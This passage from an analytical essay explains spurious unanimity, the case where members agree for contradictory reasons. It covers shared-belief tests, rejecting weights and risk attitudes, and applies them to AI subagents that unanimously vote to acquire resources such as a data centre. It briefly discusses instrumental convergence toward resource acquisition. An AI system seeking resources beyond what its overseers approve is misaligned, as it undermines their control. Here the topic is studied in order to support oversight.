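# Spurious unanimity: when subagents agree on a risky acquisition for incompatible reasons

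## What spurious unanimity is

Spurious unanimity is agreement on a course of action among parties whose reasons for it conflict. Economists and philosophers use the term mostly for choices under uncertainty, where two people who want opposite outcomes can vote the same way because they also expect opposite outcomes.

The usual example is a duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight at dawn, though either can still back down. If they do fight, one wins and the other dies. Each man values his own victory at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, so the best result for one is the worst for the other. Each is also at least 85 percent sure that he will win. A man who is exactly 85 percent sure can work out what the duel is worth to him by multiplying each value by its probability and adding:

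0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10

Staying in bed is worth 0, so he fights. His opponent does the same sum, also believing himself the likely winner, and fights too. The duel is worth p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, to a man who gives himself a probability p of winning. This is positive only if p is above five sixths, about 83 percent, so their 85 percent is barely enough. At even odds the duel would be worth −2 to each of them and both would stay home. They fight only because their beliefs contradict each other. Each gives himself an 85 percent chance of winning, but the two chances can't add up to more than 100 percent because only one man can win.

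### The terms, taken from the duel

The two men are the *members*, the parties whose agreement counts. The *states* are the ways the world may turn out, which no member controls. Here there are two: in one the first man would win a duel, in the other the second man would. A member's *belief* is his probabilities over the states. His *utility* is a number for how much he values an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by his belief. For member i and option a,

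EU_i(a) = Σ_s P_i(s) × U_i(a(s))

where the sum runs over the states s, P_i(s) is the probability that member i gives to s, and a(s) is the outcome that option a yields in that state. The set-up comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if by this formula, with a belief and a utility function of his own. The formula never compares one member's utilities with another's. Nobody needs to know whether victory would be as great a good for the first man as for the second to see that both will say yes.

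The *Pareto principle* is the rule that if every member of a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. The principle ranks the duel above no duel if we apply it before anyone knows the state (*ex ante*), since both men prefer to fight. It does not favour the duel if we apply it to the outcomes (*ex post*), because whichever man wins, the other would have been better off not fighting.

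### Mongin's bridge and the origin of the term

Fleurbaey (2020), in the obituary *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, credits Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, with coining the phrase "spurious unanimity" and illustrates it with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Mongin wrote his paper on the idea for a conference in New Orleans in March 1997. It circulated for years as a working paper, and Gilboa and colleagues credited the term to the 1997 version before *Economics and Philosophy* published the paper, nearly unchanged, online in November 2015 and in print in 2016. The underlying worry is older. Howard Raiffa, in lectures on decision analysis published in 1968, noticed that every expert on a panel can prefer one option while the panel's average utilities and average probabilities favour the other.

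Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes cases where people share both a preference and the reasons for it from cases where "they agree on their expressed preferences while differing on their reasons". He calls the second kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it has no normative force. In Savage's theory, a member's reasons can only be the probabilities he assigns to states and the utilities he assigns to outcomes, so a difference in reasons is fairly clearly a difference in one or both of these.

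His own example is a bridge. L is a poor country with old crafts, a simple and fairly clean agriculture and a peaceful social life. T, across the river, is growing fast and Westernising quickly. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L thinks the old way of life is backward, and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end it within a generation. The other group treasures L's traditions and thinks the country is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor without threatening those traditions. Both groups want the bridge, but the traditionalists would oppose it if they came to believe the modernisers' forecast.

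Mongin also gives the pattern in algebra. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Option a yields c if E happens and c′ if it does not, and option b yields the reverse. The first member thinks E more likely than not and prefers c. The second thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′. Subtract the expected utility of b from that of a, collect terms, and for each member the difference is

EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

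Both brackets are positive for the first member and negative for the second. Their product is positive in either case, so both members prefer a. Gilboa and colleagues say that the disagreement over tastes and the disagreement over beliefs "cancel out". If the members disagreed only about E, or only about the outcomes, just one bracket would change sign between them and they would prefer different options.

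In this version the members' beliefs only have to fall on opposite sides of one half. The duel requires 83 percent, because its alternative is a safe 0 and its loss is five times the gain. Mongin shows that within Savage's framework it is enough for two members' beliefs to differ at all, provided they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. Someone free to design the options can then create a spurious agreement by building a new event out of old ones. Suppose that one member gives rain a probability of 30 percent and the other 20 percent. Both think rain unlikely, so rain itself cannot serve as E. Now let E be "it rains, or it stays dry and a fair die shows 1 or 2". The first member's probability for E is 0.30 + 0.70/3, about 0.53, and the second's is 0.20 + 0.80/3, about 0.47, so they fall on opposite sides of one half. If the first member prefers c to c′ and the second prefers c′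 to c, both will choose an option that yields c on E and c′ otherwise over one with those outcomes swapped.

Spurious unanimity doesn't require anyone to reason badly. Mongin stressed that his members are reflective people who can state and defend their reasons, and each duellist calculates correctly given his beliefs. The conflict becomes visible only when someone compares the members' reasons.

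In spurious unanimity, every member sincerely prefers the option. Mongin mentions a different problem, in which voters elect a candidate unanimously because of tactical voting, although some of them would have preferred a rival. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example of spurious unanimity that does involve votes. Some people want an amendment to pass and believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. The rest want it to fail and believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps sincerely support a proposal to settle the matter by a two-thirds rule, because each expects to win under it.

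Mongin's definition also covers cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everybody knows for certain that the traditional life will disappear and the poor will be better off. One group, the "cynics", want the traditions gone but would prefer the poor to stay poor, since they fear that better-off people will demand more of a say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be better off but want the traditions to survive. Each group decides that what it gains outweighs what it dislikes, so both back the bridge for opposite reasons, even though they share the same beliefs. The version with uncertainty matters most for gambles, because there each member can expect to get what it wants even though some of them must be wrong.

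### Subagents and composites

A *composite* is a system whose choices come from several members, each with its own goals and possibly its own beliefs. The members need not be people. When we would think of the composite as one agent, its members are *subagents*.

Engineers already build composites that require agreement. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the bank Santander's AI lab, had six modules assess six designs for a protocol that keeps networked computers in agreement even when some of them fail or send false information. Three modules ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on OpenAI's GPT-4, and each was told to judge by its own standard. One of the four decision rules in the comparison accepted a design only if no module vetoed it. The trial was small and involved no gamble, so it is evidence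 that people build such systems, but not much evidence of how those systems would handle risk. Unanimity is also one of seven decision rules that *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares for groups of language models that debate a question before answering it.

Subagents may also exist inside one neural network. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model a network as a combination of members, each with a probability distribution over outcomes and a welfare function that serves as its utility. They call the members a "unanimously compositional group" if each expects at least as much welfare under the group's combined belief as under its own. This is unanimity about belonging to the group, not about taking a particular gamble. Their general definition gives each member a separate belief and goal, but they then specialise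 to the case where a member's welfare is the logarithm of its own probability, which ties its goal to its belief. The distinction between the general and special cases matters here because Mongin suspected that spurious unanimity would arise in any theory that lets beliefs and desires vary independently.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first arise in a network of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another. They write that such agents could form a group agent, as people do in a corporation, and that the group might have beliefs and motives distinct from its members'.

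When outcomes are certain, a rule that lets any member block a change makes a group cautious. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay about composite agents with this kind of rule, gives an example with two members, John and David, and three pizza toppings. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can only get to pepperoni through anchovy, they keep the mushroom pizza.

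The veto ensures that no member ends up worse off when outcomes are certain, but under uncertainty it ensures only that no member expects to end up worse off, given its own belief. Neither duellist uses its veto, even though one of them is bound to lose 5.

Subagents with conflicting aims are likely to agree on acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals are useful for such a wide range of further goals that we can predict a minimally rational agent will pursue them, even if we don't know what it finally wants. Acquiring resources is a standard example. Two subagents may want the same data centre, each for its own project. Suppose the data centre will turn out to suit only one of the projects, and each subagent is confident that it will be its own. Both then vote to buy, just as two duellists both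 agree to fight because each expects to win.

Whoever has to approve the purchase sees two votes in favour and none against, and has to decide how much weight to give that agreement. This raises the question of whether the composite, if it acts whenever all its members agree, will take risks for resources that a single agent, with one belief and one set of goals, would refuse.

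## Test whether any shared belief would justify the gamble

Suppose a composite has two members, A and B, each holding 6 resource units. A seller offers them a facility for all 12 units. Only one of them will be able to use it, and nobody yet knows which. In state 1 the facility is worth 10 units to A and nothing to B, and in state 2 these values are reversed. Each member's utility is the number of units it ends up with. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.2.

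If they buy, A expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 units, against the 6 it has now. B assigns a probability of 0.8 to state 2 instead, so it also expects 8. Both vote yes, but the purchase reduces their combined total from 12 units to 10 in either state.

An approver who has no idea which state is more likely can still ask what each member would have to believe in order to vote yes. Let p be the probability of state 1. A gains 4 units in state 1 and loses 6 in state 2, and for B it is the other way round, so

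A's expected gain = 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

B's expected gain = −6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 10p

A wants the facility only if p is above 0.6, and B only if p is below 0.4. Whatever value of p they agreed on, at least one of them would stop wanting the facility.

This is the shared-belief test. Two of the economists behind the duel example proposed it with a new co-author: Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that a unanimous preference for option f over option g should count for the group only if some single belief, held by everyone, would still make everyone prefer f. In symbols, there must be a belief p₀ such that

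Σ_s p₀(s) × U_i(f(s)) > Σ_s p₀(s) × U_i(g(s))

for every member i with a stake, meaning every member who is not indifferent between f and g in all states. Nobody has to hold p₀. It only has to exist. The reason for asking is that if no such belief exists, anyone who accepts the vote must also accept that at least one voter reasoned from a mistaken belief.

Unanimous votes then fall into three kinds, and changing the facility's payoffs gives an example of each. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, A and B would vote to pay 12 units for any of these:

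| Units for A and B in state 1 | Units for A and B in state 2 | Values of p at which both expect to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 | all |
| 10 and 4 | 4 and 10 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | none |

In the top row everyone gains in every state, so the members' beliefs don't matter. In the middle row each member risks 2 units to gain 4. A and B disagree about the odds, but if both thought the states equally likely, each would expect 7 units and still want the facility. Gilboa and colleagues describe an entrepreneur and an investor who disagree about a start-up's chances, but whose deal would suit both under either forecast. The bottom row, the original purchase, is the only one where the vote depends on the members contradicting each other.

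A vote of the top kind is a good reason to go ahead, at least if the list of states is complete. A vote of the middle kind passes the test, but the belief that supports it may be silly, so the gamble can still be bad.

### The linear programme and the rejecting weights

With two members and two states, a pair of inequalities settles the matter. For larger cases Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, write the test as a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are a probability p(s) for each state and a number y:

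maximise y

subject to Σ_s p(s) × [U_i(f(s)) − U_i(g(s))] ≥ y for every member i with a stake,

with the p(s) non-negative and adding up to 1.

The solution gives the shared belief that makes the smallest expected gain of any member as large as possible, and y is that gain. The gamble passes if y is positive. A computer can solve a linear programme in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so computing time is no reason to skip the test.

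For the facility purchase, the constraints are 10p − 6 ≥ y and 4 − 10p ≥ y. Adding them gives −2 ≥ 2y, so y is at most −1, which it reaches at p = 0.5. Even under the most favourable shared belief, each member expects to lose one unit. For the facility in the middle row of the table, the maximum y is +1.

Adding the two constraints eliminated p, and the same method works in general. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a supporting belief exists if and only if, for every set of weights on the members with a stake (non-negative numbers that add up to 1), the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under f than under g in at least one state. So a gamble fails the test exactly when there is some set of weights, called *rejecting weights*, for which the weighted sum does not rise in any state. For the facility purchase, one half on each member works, because the weighted sum changes by ½ × 4 +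 ½ × (−6) = −1 in state 1 and by the same amount in state 2.

Rejecting weights rule out any shared belief under which every member expects to gain. If the weighted sum of the members' gains isn't positive in any state, its expected value isn't positive under any belief. But if every member expected to gain under one belief, that expected value would be positive.

It is harder to prove the converse, that suitable weights always exist when no suitable belief does. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a game in which one player picks a state and her opponent picks a member. He pays her that member's gain in that state, or she pays him if it is a loss. If both pick at random, her probabilities amount to a belief and his amount to a set of weights. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the most she can guarantee herself on average equals the least he can hold her to. So if no belief guarantees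 her a positive amount, he has weights that hold her average to zero or less in every state. In the facility game, both players do best by tossing a fair coin, and she loses 1 unit a round on average, which is the y of the linear programme.

The weights can also represent a person's chances of being each member when she doesn't know which one she will be. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B would reject the facility even after learning the state, because she loses a unit on average in either state.

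Rejecting weights need not be equal, and there may be a range of them. For the facility purchase, any weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 works, with the rest on B. A weight of 0.7 doesn't, because the weighted sum then rises by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 in state 1. So a failed test implies that at least one agent maximising a weighted sum of the members' utilities would gain nothing by accepting, whatever it believed, but not that every such agent would refuse.

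The test depends only on the sign of y, so it doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's. Doubling all of A's utility numbers would move the best y from −1 to about −1.33 and the balancing weights from one half each to one third on A and two thirds on B, but the purchase would still fail.

The same pairing of beliefs with weights appears in the choice of voting rules. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, a rule is robust if, under every belief in a given set, at least one voter has a better than even chance of getting the result he wants. This holds exactly when there are weights on the voters such that, with the same weights, the weighted average of their chances is above one half under every belief in the set.

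### The oil-price bet and the bookmaker

Gilboa and colleagues use a bet on the price of oil as an example of a trade that fails this test. Ann and Bill each have a dollar and care only about their expected number of dollars. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each now expects 2/3 × 2, or about $1.33. To gain from the bet, Ann needs the probability to be above one half and Bill needs it to be below, so no shared belief supports it. The best y is 0, because the bet only moves money between them.

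They contrast this with a trade in fruit. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so they swap, leaving her with two apples and him with two bananas. If "apple" means "a dollar if oil is expensive" and "banana" means "a dollar if oil is cheap", the equations for the two trades are the same, and standard equilibrium theory treats them alike. But Alice and Bob can have different tastes in fruit without either being wrong, whereas if she puts the probability of expensive oil at 2/3 and he puts it at 1/3, at least one of them must be wrong.

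The facility purchase is equivalent to the oil bet plus a fee. Each member exchanges a certain 6 units for either 10 or 0, which is the same as giving up 1 unit and then staking the other 5 on its own state. A and B are in effect paying the seller 2 units in total to bet against each other.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a well-known story with the same structure. The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson disagree about whether a pillow has a natural filling. Each is 90 percent sure he is right, and they bet $100. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner has to replace it for $50. Each expects to make 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

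A second theorem of Gilboa and colleagues gives the members themselves reason to worry about such a vote. It assumes that each member cares only about its own wealth, prefers more to less and doesn't seek risk. Under these assumptions, a swap fails the shared-belief test if and only if an outsider can design side bets that sum to zero in every state and that the participating members would accept from any riskless starting point. The outsider doesn't need to know their beliefs, only that those beliefs led them to agree to the swap.

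Suppose A and B vote for the facility but the sale falls through, so they still have 6 units each. A bookmaker who has heard about the vote knows that A's p is above 0.6 and B's is below 0.4. He offers A a contract that pays A 1 unit in state 1 and costs it 1 unit in state 2, and he offers B the reverse. A values its contract at 2p − 1, which must be more than 0.2, and B also values its contract at more than 0.2, so both accept when he charges them 0.1 each. The two contracts cancel out, and he keeps 0.2 units in either state.

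Anyone who knew how much two people's beliefs differed could find a bet to sell them. The theorem shows that when a vote fails the test, a bookmaker can find such a bet from the vote alone. He can't do this when the vote passes. If A and B vote for the facility in the middle row of the table, he learns only that A's p is above 1/3 and B's is below 2/3. They may both think the odds are even, in which case he has nothing to sell them. Gilboa and colleagues warn that their result is not a practical way to make money. Still, a composite that accepts whatever its members unanimously accept has reason to be careful about who can see its votes and design offers around them.

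### How little disagreement it takes

Members can agree spuriously even when their probabilities are closer than 0.8 and 0.2, a gap that may be rare. In Mongin's construction, two members who want opposite outcomes both choose option a only because they put the probability of event E on opposite sides of one half, so their vote always fails the shared-belief test. A designer only has to find such an event to produce a spuriously unanimous vote.

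The trick with rain and a die works in general. Suppose the members give some event F the probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₂ < p₁ < ½. Let E be the event that F happens, or that F doesn't happen and a device with a known chance q comes up. Member i then gives E the probability p_i + (1 − p_i)q, and the two members fall on opposite sides of one half whenever

(½ − p₁)/(1 − p₁) < q < (½ − p₂)/(1 − p₂)

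The left side is always smaller than the right, so some q fits between them. With rain probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, any q between about 0.29 and 0.37 works. If both members think F is more likely than not, the designer starts with "F doesn't happen" instead.

Mongin doesn't need a die because Savage's axioms imply that each member's probabilities are "nonatomic". This means a member can divide any event of positive probability into two smaller events in any proportion. So whenever two members' beliefs differ at all, infinitely many events like E already exist.

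This shows that spurious votes are possible, but how often a composite meets one depends on who draws up its options. A small disagreement can't support a very wasteful purchase. Suppose that the facility is worth V units to the winner, that each member still gives up 6, and that A wins if E happens. A votes yes if V × P_A(E) is above 6, and B votes yes if V × (1 − P_B(E)) is above 6. Adding the two conditions gives V > 12/(1 + P_A(E) − P_B(E)). In the rain example, A and B assign E probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, so they would give up 12 units for a facility worth about 11.3. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they would do so for any facility worth more than 7.5.

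### Utilities without beliefs

To run the test, the approver needs only each member's utility in each state, with and without the purchase. The approver doesn't need to know the members' beliefs, because their votes already show that each expects to gain under its own. Gilboa and colleagues count this as an advantage, since beliefs are hard to observe and people can misreport them.

They imagine an authority that has to approve mergers, acquisitions and financial swaps. The parties would submit a list of states, their holdings before and after the deal, and one belief under which none of them loses. The authority would fix the permitted utility functions in advance, perhaps with more risk aversion for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. It would not need to settle what the parties really think. Whoever approves a composite's purchases could use the same procedure.

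The difficulty is where the utilities come from. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, report an objection by the finance scholar Darrell Duffie: nobody can separate beliefs from tastes just by observing choices. The facility purchase shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that A actually thinks the states equally likely, but that a unit is worth 1.6 to it in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, perhaps because its project can use resources much better in state 1. If it holds x units in state 1 and z in state 2, its expected utility is

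0.5 × 1.6x + 0.5 × 0.4z = 0.8x + 0.2z

This is the formula we started with, so A would make the same choices as before in every situation. If B is A's mirror image, the members share a belief and each expects to gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so the purchase passes the test, as a trade in apples and bananas would.

The approver can't find out which story is true by counting votes. Gayer and colleagues reply that probabilities are more than a summary of someone's choices, since people use evidence to argue about how likely something is but rarely try to prove that someone should prefer carrots to broccoli. That seems right for people. For a subagent, it helps if a designer gave it an explicit goal, because the approver can then take the utilities from that goal. If nobody knows the goal, the test has no reliable input.

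### Stricter tests

The shared-belief test is deliberately lenient, and someone who controls the list of states can exploit that. Suppose the facility purchase has a third state, in which the facility is worth 20 units to each member. Both members think this state is impossible, so they vote as before. But the purchase now passes the test, because both would expect to gain under a shared belief that gives the new state a probability above 1/15 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Under that belief, each member would gain 14 units in the new state and lose 1 on average otherwise. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that the states need to be chosen carefully.

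Gilboa and colleagues argue against accepting only beliefs that lie between the members' own, which in general means weighted averages of them. If the members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and all of them may be. In their example, Amy gives three states the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. The trade gains Amy 1 in state 1 and loses her 1 in state 3. It loses Bruce 1 in state 1 and gains him 1 in state 2. For a shared belief to give both an expected gain, state 2 must be likelier than state 1, and state 1 likelier than state 3. Neither of them thinks state 2 is likelier than state 3, so no weighted average of their beliefs would justify the trade for both. The probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 would, and they are close to what each of them already believes, so it would be odd to rule them out.

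Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a middle course in which the shared belief must match the members' probabilities wherever they already agree. In his version of the pillow bet, Alice and Bob disagree about which of two ordinary fillings is more likely, but both give a 10 percent chance to a valuable goose-down filling, from which both would profit. A shared belief that goose down has a 70 percent chance would justify the bet under the lenient test, but Qu's test rejects that belief because both bettors put the chance at 10 percent. The rule also excludes the imaginary third state, while Amy and Bruce, who don't agree on the probability of any state, still pass. I think this is the best of the amendments, though the approver must at least know where the members agree.

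Brunnermeier and colleagues depart further from the original test by assuming a planner who is sure that some of the members' beliefs are distorted but can't tell which. The planner ignores the votes and compares the options under every weighted average of the members' beliefs. If the members' utilities are weighted equally, buying the facility lowers total utility by 2 under every such average, so the planner ranks it below keeping the units. This result is stronger than failing the shared-belief test, which removes the vote as a reason to buy but doesn't establish that refusing is better.

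A second version of the criterion does not use equal weights. Under A's belief, the purchase gives A an expected 8 units and B an expected 2. If they did not buy the facility and B gave A 3 units, they would have 9 and 3, so both would do better. Under B's belief, A would make the gift to B instead. For any average of the two beliefs, some transfer leaves both members better off than the purchase would, although the size of the transfer depends on the belief.

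Their criterion gives stronger verdicts, but sometimes it gives none. Suppose the facility were worth 14 units to B in state 2 instead of 10. The total would then fall by 2 in state 1 and rise by 2 in state 2, so A's belief would count against the purchase and B's in favour. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. The shared-belief test still gives an answer, because A needs p above 0.6 and B needs it below 0.57, so no shared belief satisfies both. Which belief a planner with these worries should adopt is still an open question, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses it.

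Gayer and colleagues make the most demanding proposal, which is that every member must gain under every member's belief. They motivate it with a conversation between Ann and her father, in a version of the story where she and Bill bet on the stock market instead of oil. Her father is willing to trust her judgement, but he points out that Bill must then be wrong, and that if she believes this, she should have told Bill to stay away from the deal. The check is simple, with n² inequalities to verify for n members, but the approver has to know everyone's beliefs.

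The stricter test also blocks deals that seem reasonable. Ada will work 16 hours a day for three years on a company she thinks has a 90 percent chance of success. Babbage gives it 30 percent, and is happy to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would want the deal at 90 percent, so it passes the lenient test. But Babbage thinks Ada is making a mistake, and would advise her against it if she were his daughter. Whether that should stop the deal depends on what the members owe one another. I would not expect strangers in a market to meet this standard, but parts of one system arguably should.

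The tests sort A and B's options as follows:

| What the test requires | 10 and 4 units | 10 and 0 units | 10 and 0, plus a state both members think impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some belief supports everyone's vote (Gilboa and colleagues) | pass | fail | pass |
| Some belief does, and it matches the members where they agree (Qu) | pass | fail | fail |
| The total rises under every average of the members' beliefs (Brunnermeier and colleagues) | pass | fail | fail |
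| Everyone gains under each member's belief (Gayer and colleagues) | fail | fail | fail |

### Bundles and stages

Crès and Tvede's main objection is that the test's result depends on what counts as one deal. Suppose Ann makes her oil bet with Cai instead of Bill. Cai shares her belief and wants insurance, because he will have $2 if oil is expensive and only 10 cents if it isn't. Bill makes his bet with Djal, who shares Bill's belief and has the opposite exposure to Cai's. Each deal passes the shared-belief test. But the deals fail if a regulator looks at them together, because Ann still needs a probability above one half and Bill still needs one below it. All four also end up with exactly the holdings they would have had if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other.

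Crès and Tvede prove that a regulator can meet three conditions only by approving every voluntary trade, including the oil bet. The regulator must approve any voluntary trade among people who share a belief, approve any bundle of unrelated trades of that kind, and not withdraw approval from one part of a bundle because another part has dropped out. The shared-belief test violates the second condition.

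Looking at deals one at a time creates the opposite problem. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two members, one certain of the first state and the other certain of the second. Step one changes the first member's utility by +2 in the first state or −1 in the second, and the second member's by −3 or +2. Any probability of the first state between 1/3 and 2/5 supports it. Step two changes the first member's utility by +2 or −3 and the second's by −1 or +2, which any probability between 3/5 and 2/3 supports. Both steps pass, but under different beliefs. Together they change the first member's utility by +4 or −4 and the second's by −4 or +4, a bet that no shared belief supports.

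Gayer and colleagues prove that members who start from riskless holdings can't reach a bet in this way if every step only redistributes what they already have. The proof doesn't cover purchases from outsiders. The facility's seller could sell A a contract that adds 4 units in state 1 and takes away 6 in state 2, and then sell B the reverse. Each contract affects only its buyer and passes the test under that buyer's own belief, but together the two contracts make up the facility purchase.

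This is a dilemma for a regulator of separate people, and Crès and Tvede have a good case for leaving Ann and Bill alone when each has found a like-minded partner. It is less of one for a composite whose members share resources. However many contracts the seller divides the facility into, the composite starts with 12 units and ends with 10, so the approver should test the whole series of purchases against what the members held at the start. The objection would be stronger if A and B really had separate budgets and neither's losses mattered to the other, but then there would be little reason to treat them as one system.

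## Separate differences of belief from differences in attitude to risk

So far A and B have treated 10 units as exactly ten times as good as 1. For most people, each further unit adds less, because they spend the first units on what they need most. Economists draw this as a curve with resources along the bottom and utility up the side. A member whose curve flattens as resources grow (a concave curve) is *risk-averse* and prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. A member whose curve steepens (a convex curve) is *risk-seeking* and prefers the gamble. A member whose curve is a straight line is *risk-neutral* and cares only about the average.

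A member's utility curve affects whether it says yes to the facility purchase, in which each member gives up a sure 6 units for either 10 or nothing. If u(0) = 0, it says yes when the probability it assigns to winning, times u(10), is more than u(6), so that probability must be above u(6)/u(10).

| Utility of x units | Probability of winning the member needs | Sure amount it finds as good as an 80 percent chance of 10 units |
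|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.775 | 6.4 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.6 | 8 |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.36 | 8.9 |

With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, A and B vote yes under all three curves, so the approver can't infer from the vote which curve they have. But the result of the shared-belief test depends on the curve. With square roots, A needs the probability of state 1 to be above 0.775 and B needs it to be below 0.225, so the purchase fails by more than before. With squares, A needs it above 0.36 and B needs it below 0.64. The purchase then passes at a shared 50 percent, because each expects a utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, against 36 for keeping its units. The composite still gives up 12 units for 10 in every state.

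A utility curve less steep than the square can also give this result. If utility is x raised to the power a, a member needs a probability above 0.6 to the power a, which falls below one half once a is above about 1.36.

### Why a wasteful gamble can pass

Gilboa and colleagues call a swap a bet if the members agree to it, each of them starts with a holding that doesn't depend on the state, and the swap doesn't raise their total in any state. They prove that if no member is risk-seeking, no bet passes the shared-belief test. The facility purchase is a bet by this definition, so it can pass the test only if some member is risk-seeking.

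The proof uses that assumption in one step. If every member gained under some shared belief, every member's average holding would have to rise, because a member that isn't risk-seeking gives up a sure amount for a gamble only if the gamble's average is higher. The average total would then rise too, which is impossible because the total doesn't rise in any state. The argument fails for members with squared utility, since at even odds they swap a sure 6 units for a gamble that averages 5.

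Risk-seekers who agree completely about the odds can still gain by gambling among themselves, without a seller. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed sum split equally among n risk-seekers. Each of them would prefer to roll a fair n-sided die and let the winner take everything.

A and B could do the same by tossing a coin for their own 12 units. Each would then have an expected utility of 0.5 × 144 = 72, compared with 50 from the facility, so even members who like risk have a reason to turn the seller down. The shared-belief test misses this because it compares the purchase only with keeping the units. An approver who finds that a purchase passes only because the members like risk should ask whether they could take a similar gamble without buying anything.

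Economists have often left risk-seekers out of their models. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that they were likely to develop a "restless, feverish character". But Lauzier and colleagues point to a large body of evidence, including a meta-analysis of 136 studies, that people commonly seek risk when they face losses. They give the example of Nick Leeson, the derivatives dealer who kept gambling after losing money until he ruined Barings Bank in 1995.

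A member can also act like a risk-seeker because its project has a minimum size. Suppose that A and B each need 10 units to do anything useful. Holding 6 is then no better than holding 0, so each would accept the facility purchase at any chance of winning above zero. That is sensible if the alternative is to keep 6 units each, but tossing a coin for all 12 would be better, because one project would then be certain to go ahead, with 2 units to spare.

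### Risk sharing: Agnes and Barry

Differences in attitude to risk can also produce good deals between people who disagree. Gilboa and colleagues tell of Agnes, a computer scientist whose start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent, for an average gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = $8.9 million. She still won't risk her own money, which makes her very risk-averse, because losing $1 million must matter to her more than nine times as much as gaining $10 million.

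Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance of success is only 30 percent, but he is risk-neutral. He puts up the $1 million in return for half of the profit. If p is the probability of success, then in millions of dollars

Barry's expected gain = 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

Agnes's expected gain = 5p

Barry wants the deal if p is above one sixth. Agnes has nothing to lose, so she wants it at any p above zero. Her estimate of 90 percent and his of 30 percent are both well above one sixth, so each would still want the deal using the other's estimate. Barry expects to make $0.8 million by his own estimate and would expect $4.4 million by hers.

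Their disagreement about the odds affects the price. To break even, Barry needs a share of the profit equal to (1 − p)/(10p), which is about 23 percent at his belief and about 1 percent at Agnes's, so she may well feel that he is getting a bargain. But they could still make a deal if they agreed about the odds, because she hates risk and he doesn't mind it. Their unanimity therefore isn't spurious by the shared-belief test.

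Gilboa and colleagues give a simple way to tell risk sharing from betting when two risk-averse members face two states and their combined holdings are the same in both. A swap they have agreed to is risk sharing if it brings each member's holdings in the two states closer together, and betting if it moves them further apart. Suppose A has 9 units in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and B has the reverse. If they trade so that A has 7 and 5 and B has 5 and 7, each still averages 6 units at even odds, with less risk. If they trade so that A has 11 and 1 and B has 1 and 11, A must think state 1 is more likely and B must think state 2 is. The approver can tell which kind of trade it is from the holdings alone, without knowing anyone's beliefs.

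### Members who overweight their best outcome

In the examples so far, a member's liking for risk comes from how it values units. Some theories of choice instead attribute it to how the member treats probabilities. In these *rank-dependent* theories, the weight of an outcome depends on how likely it is and where it ranks among the possible outcomes. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes one of them as considering both the probability of an outcome and the probability of a strictly better one.

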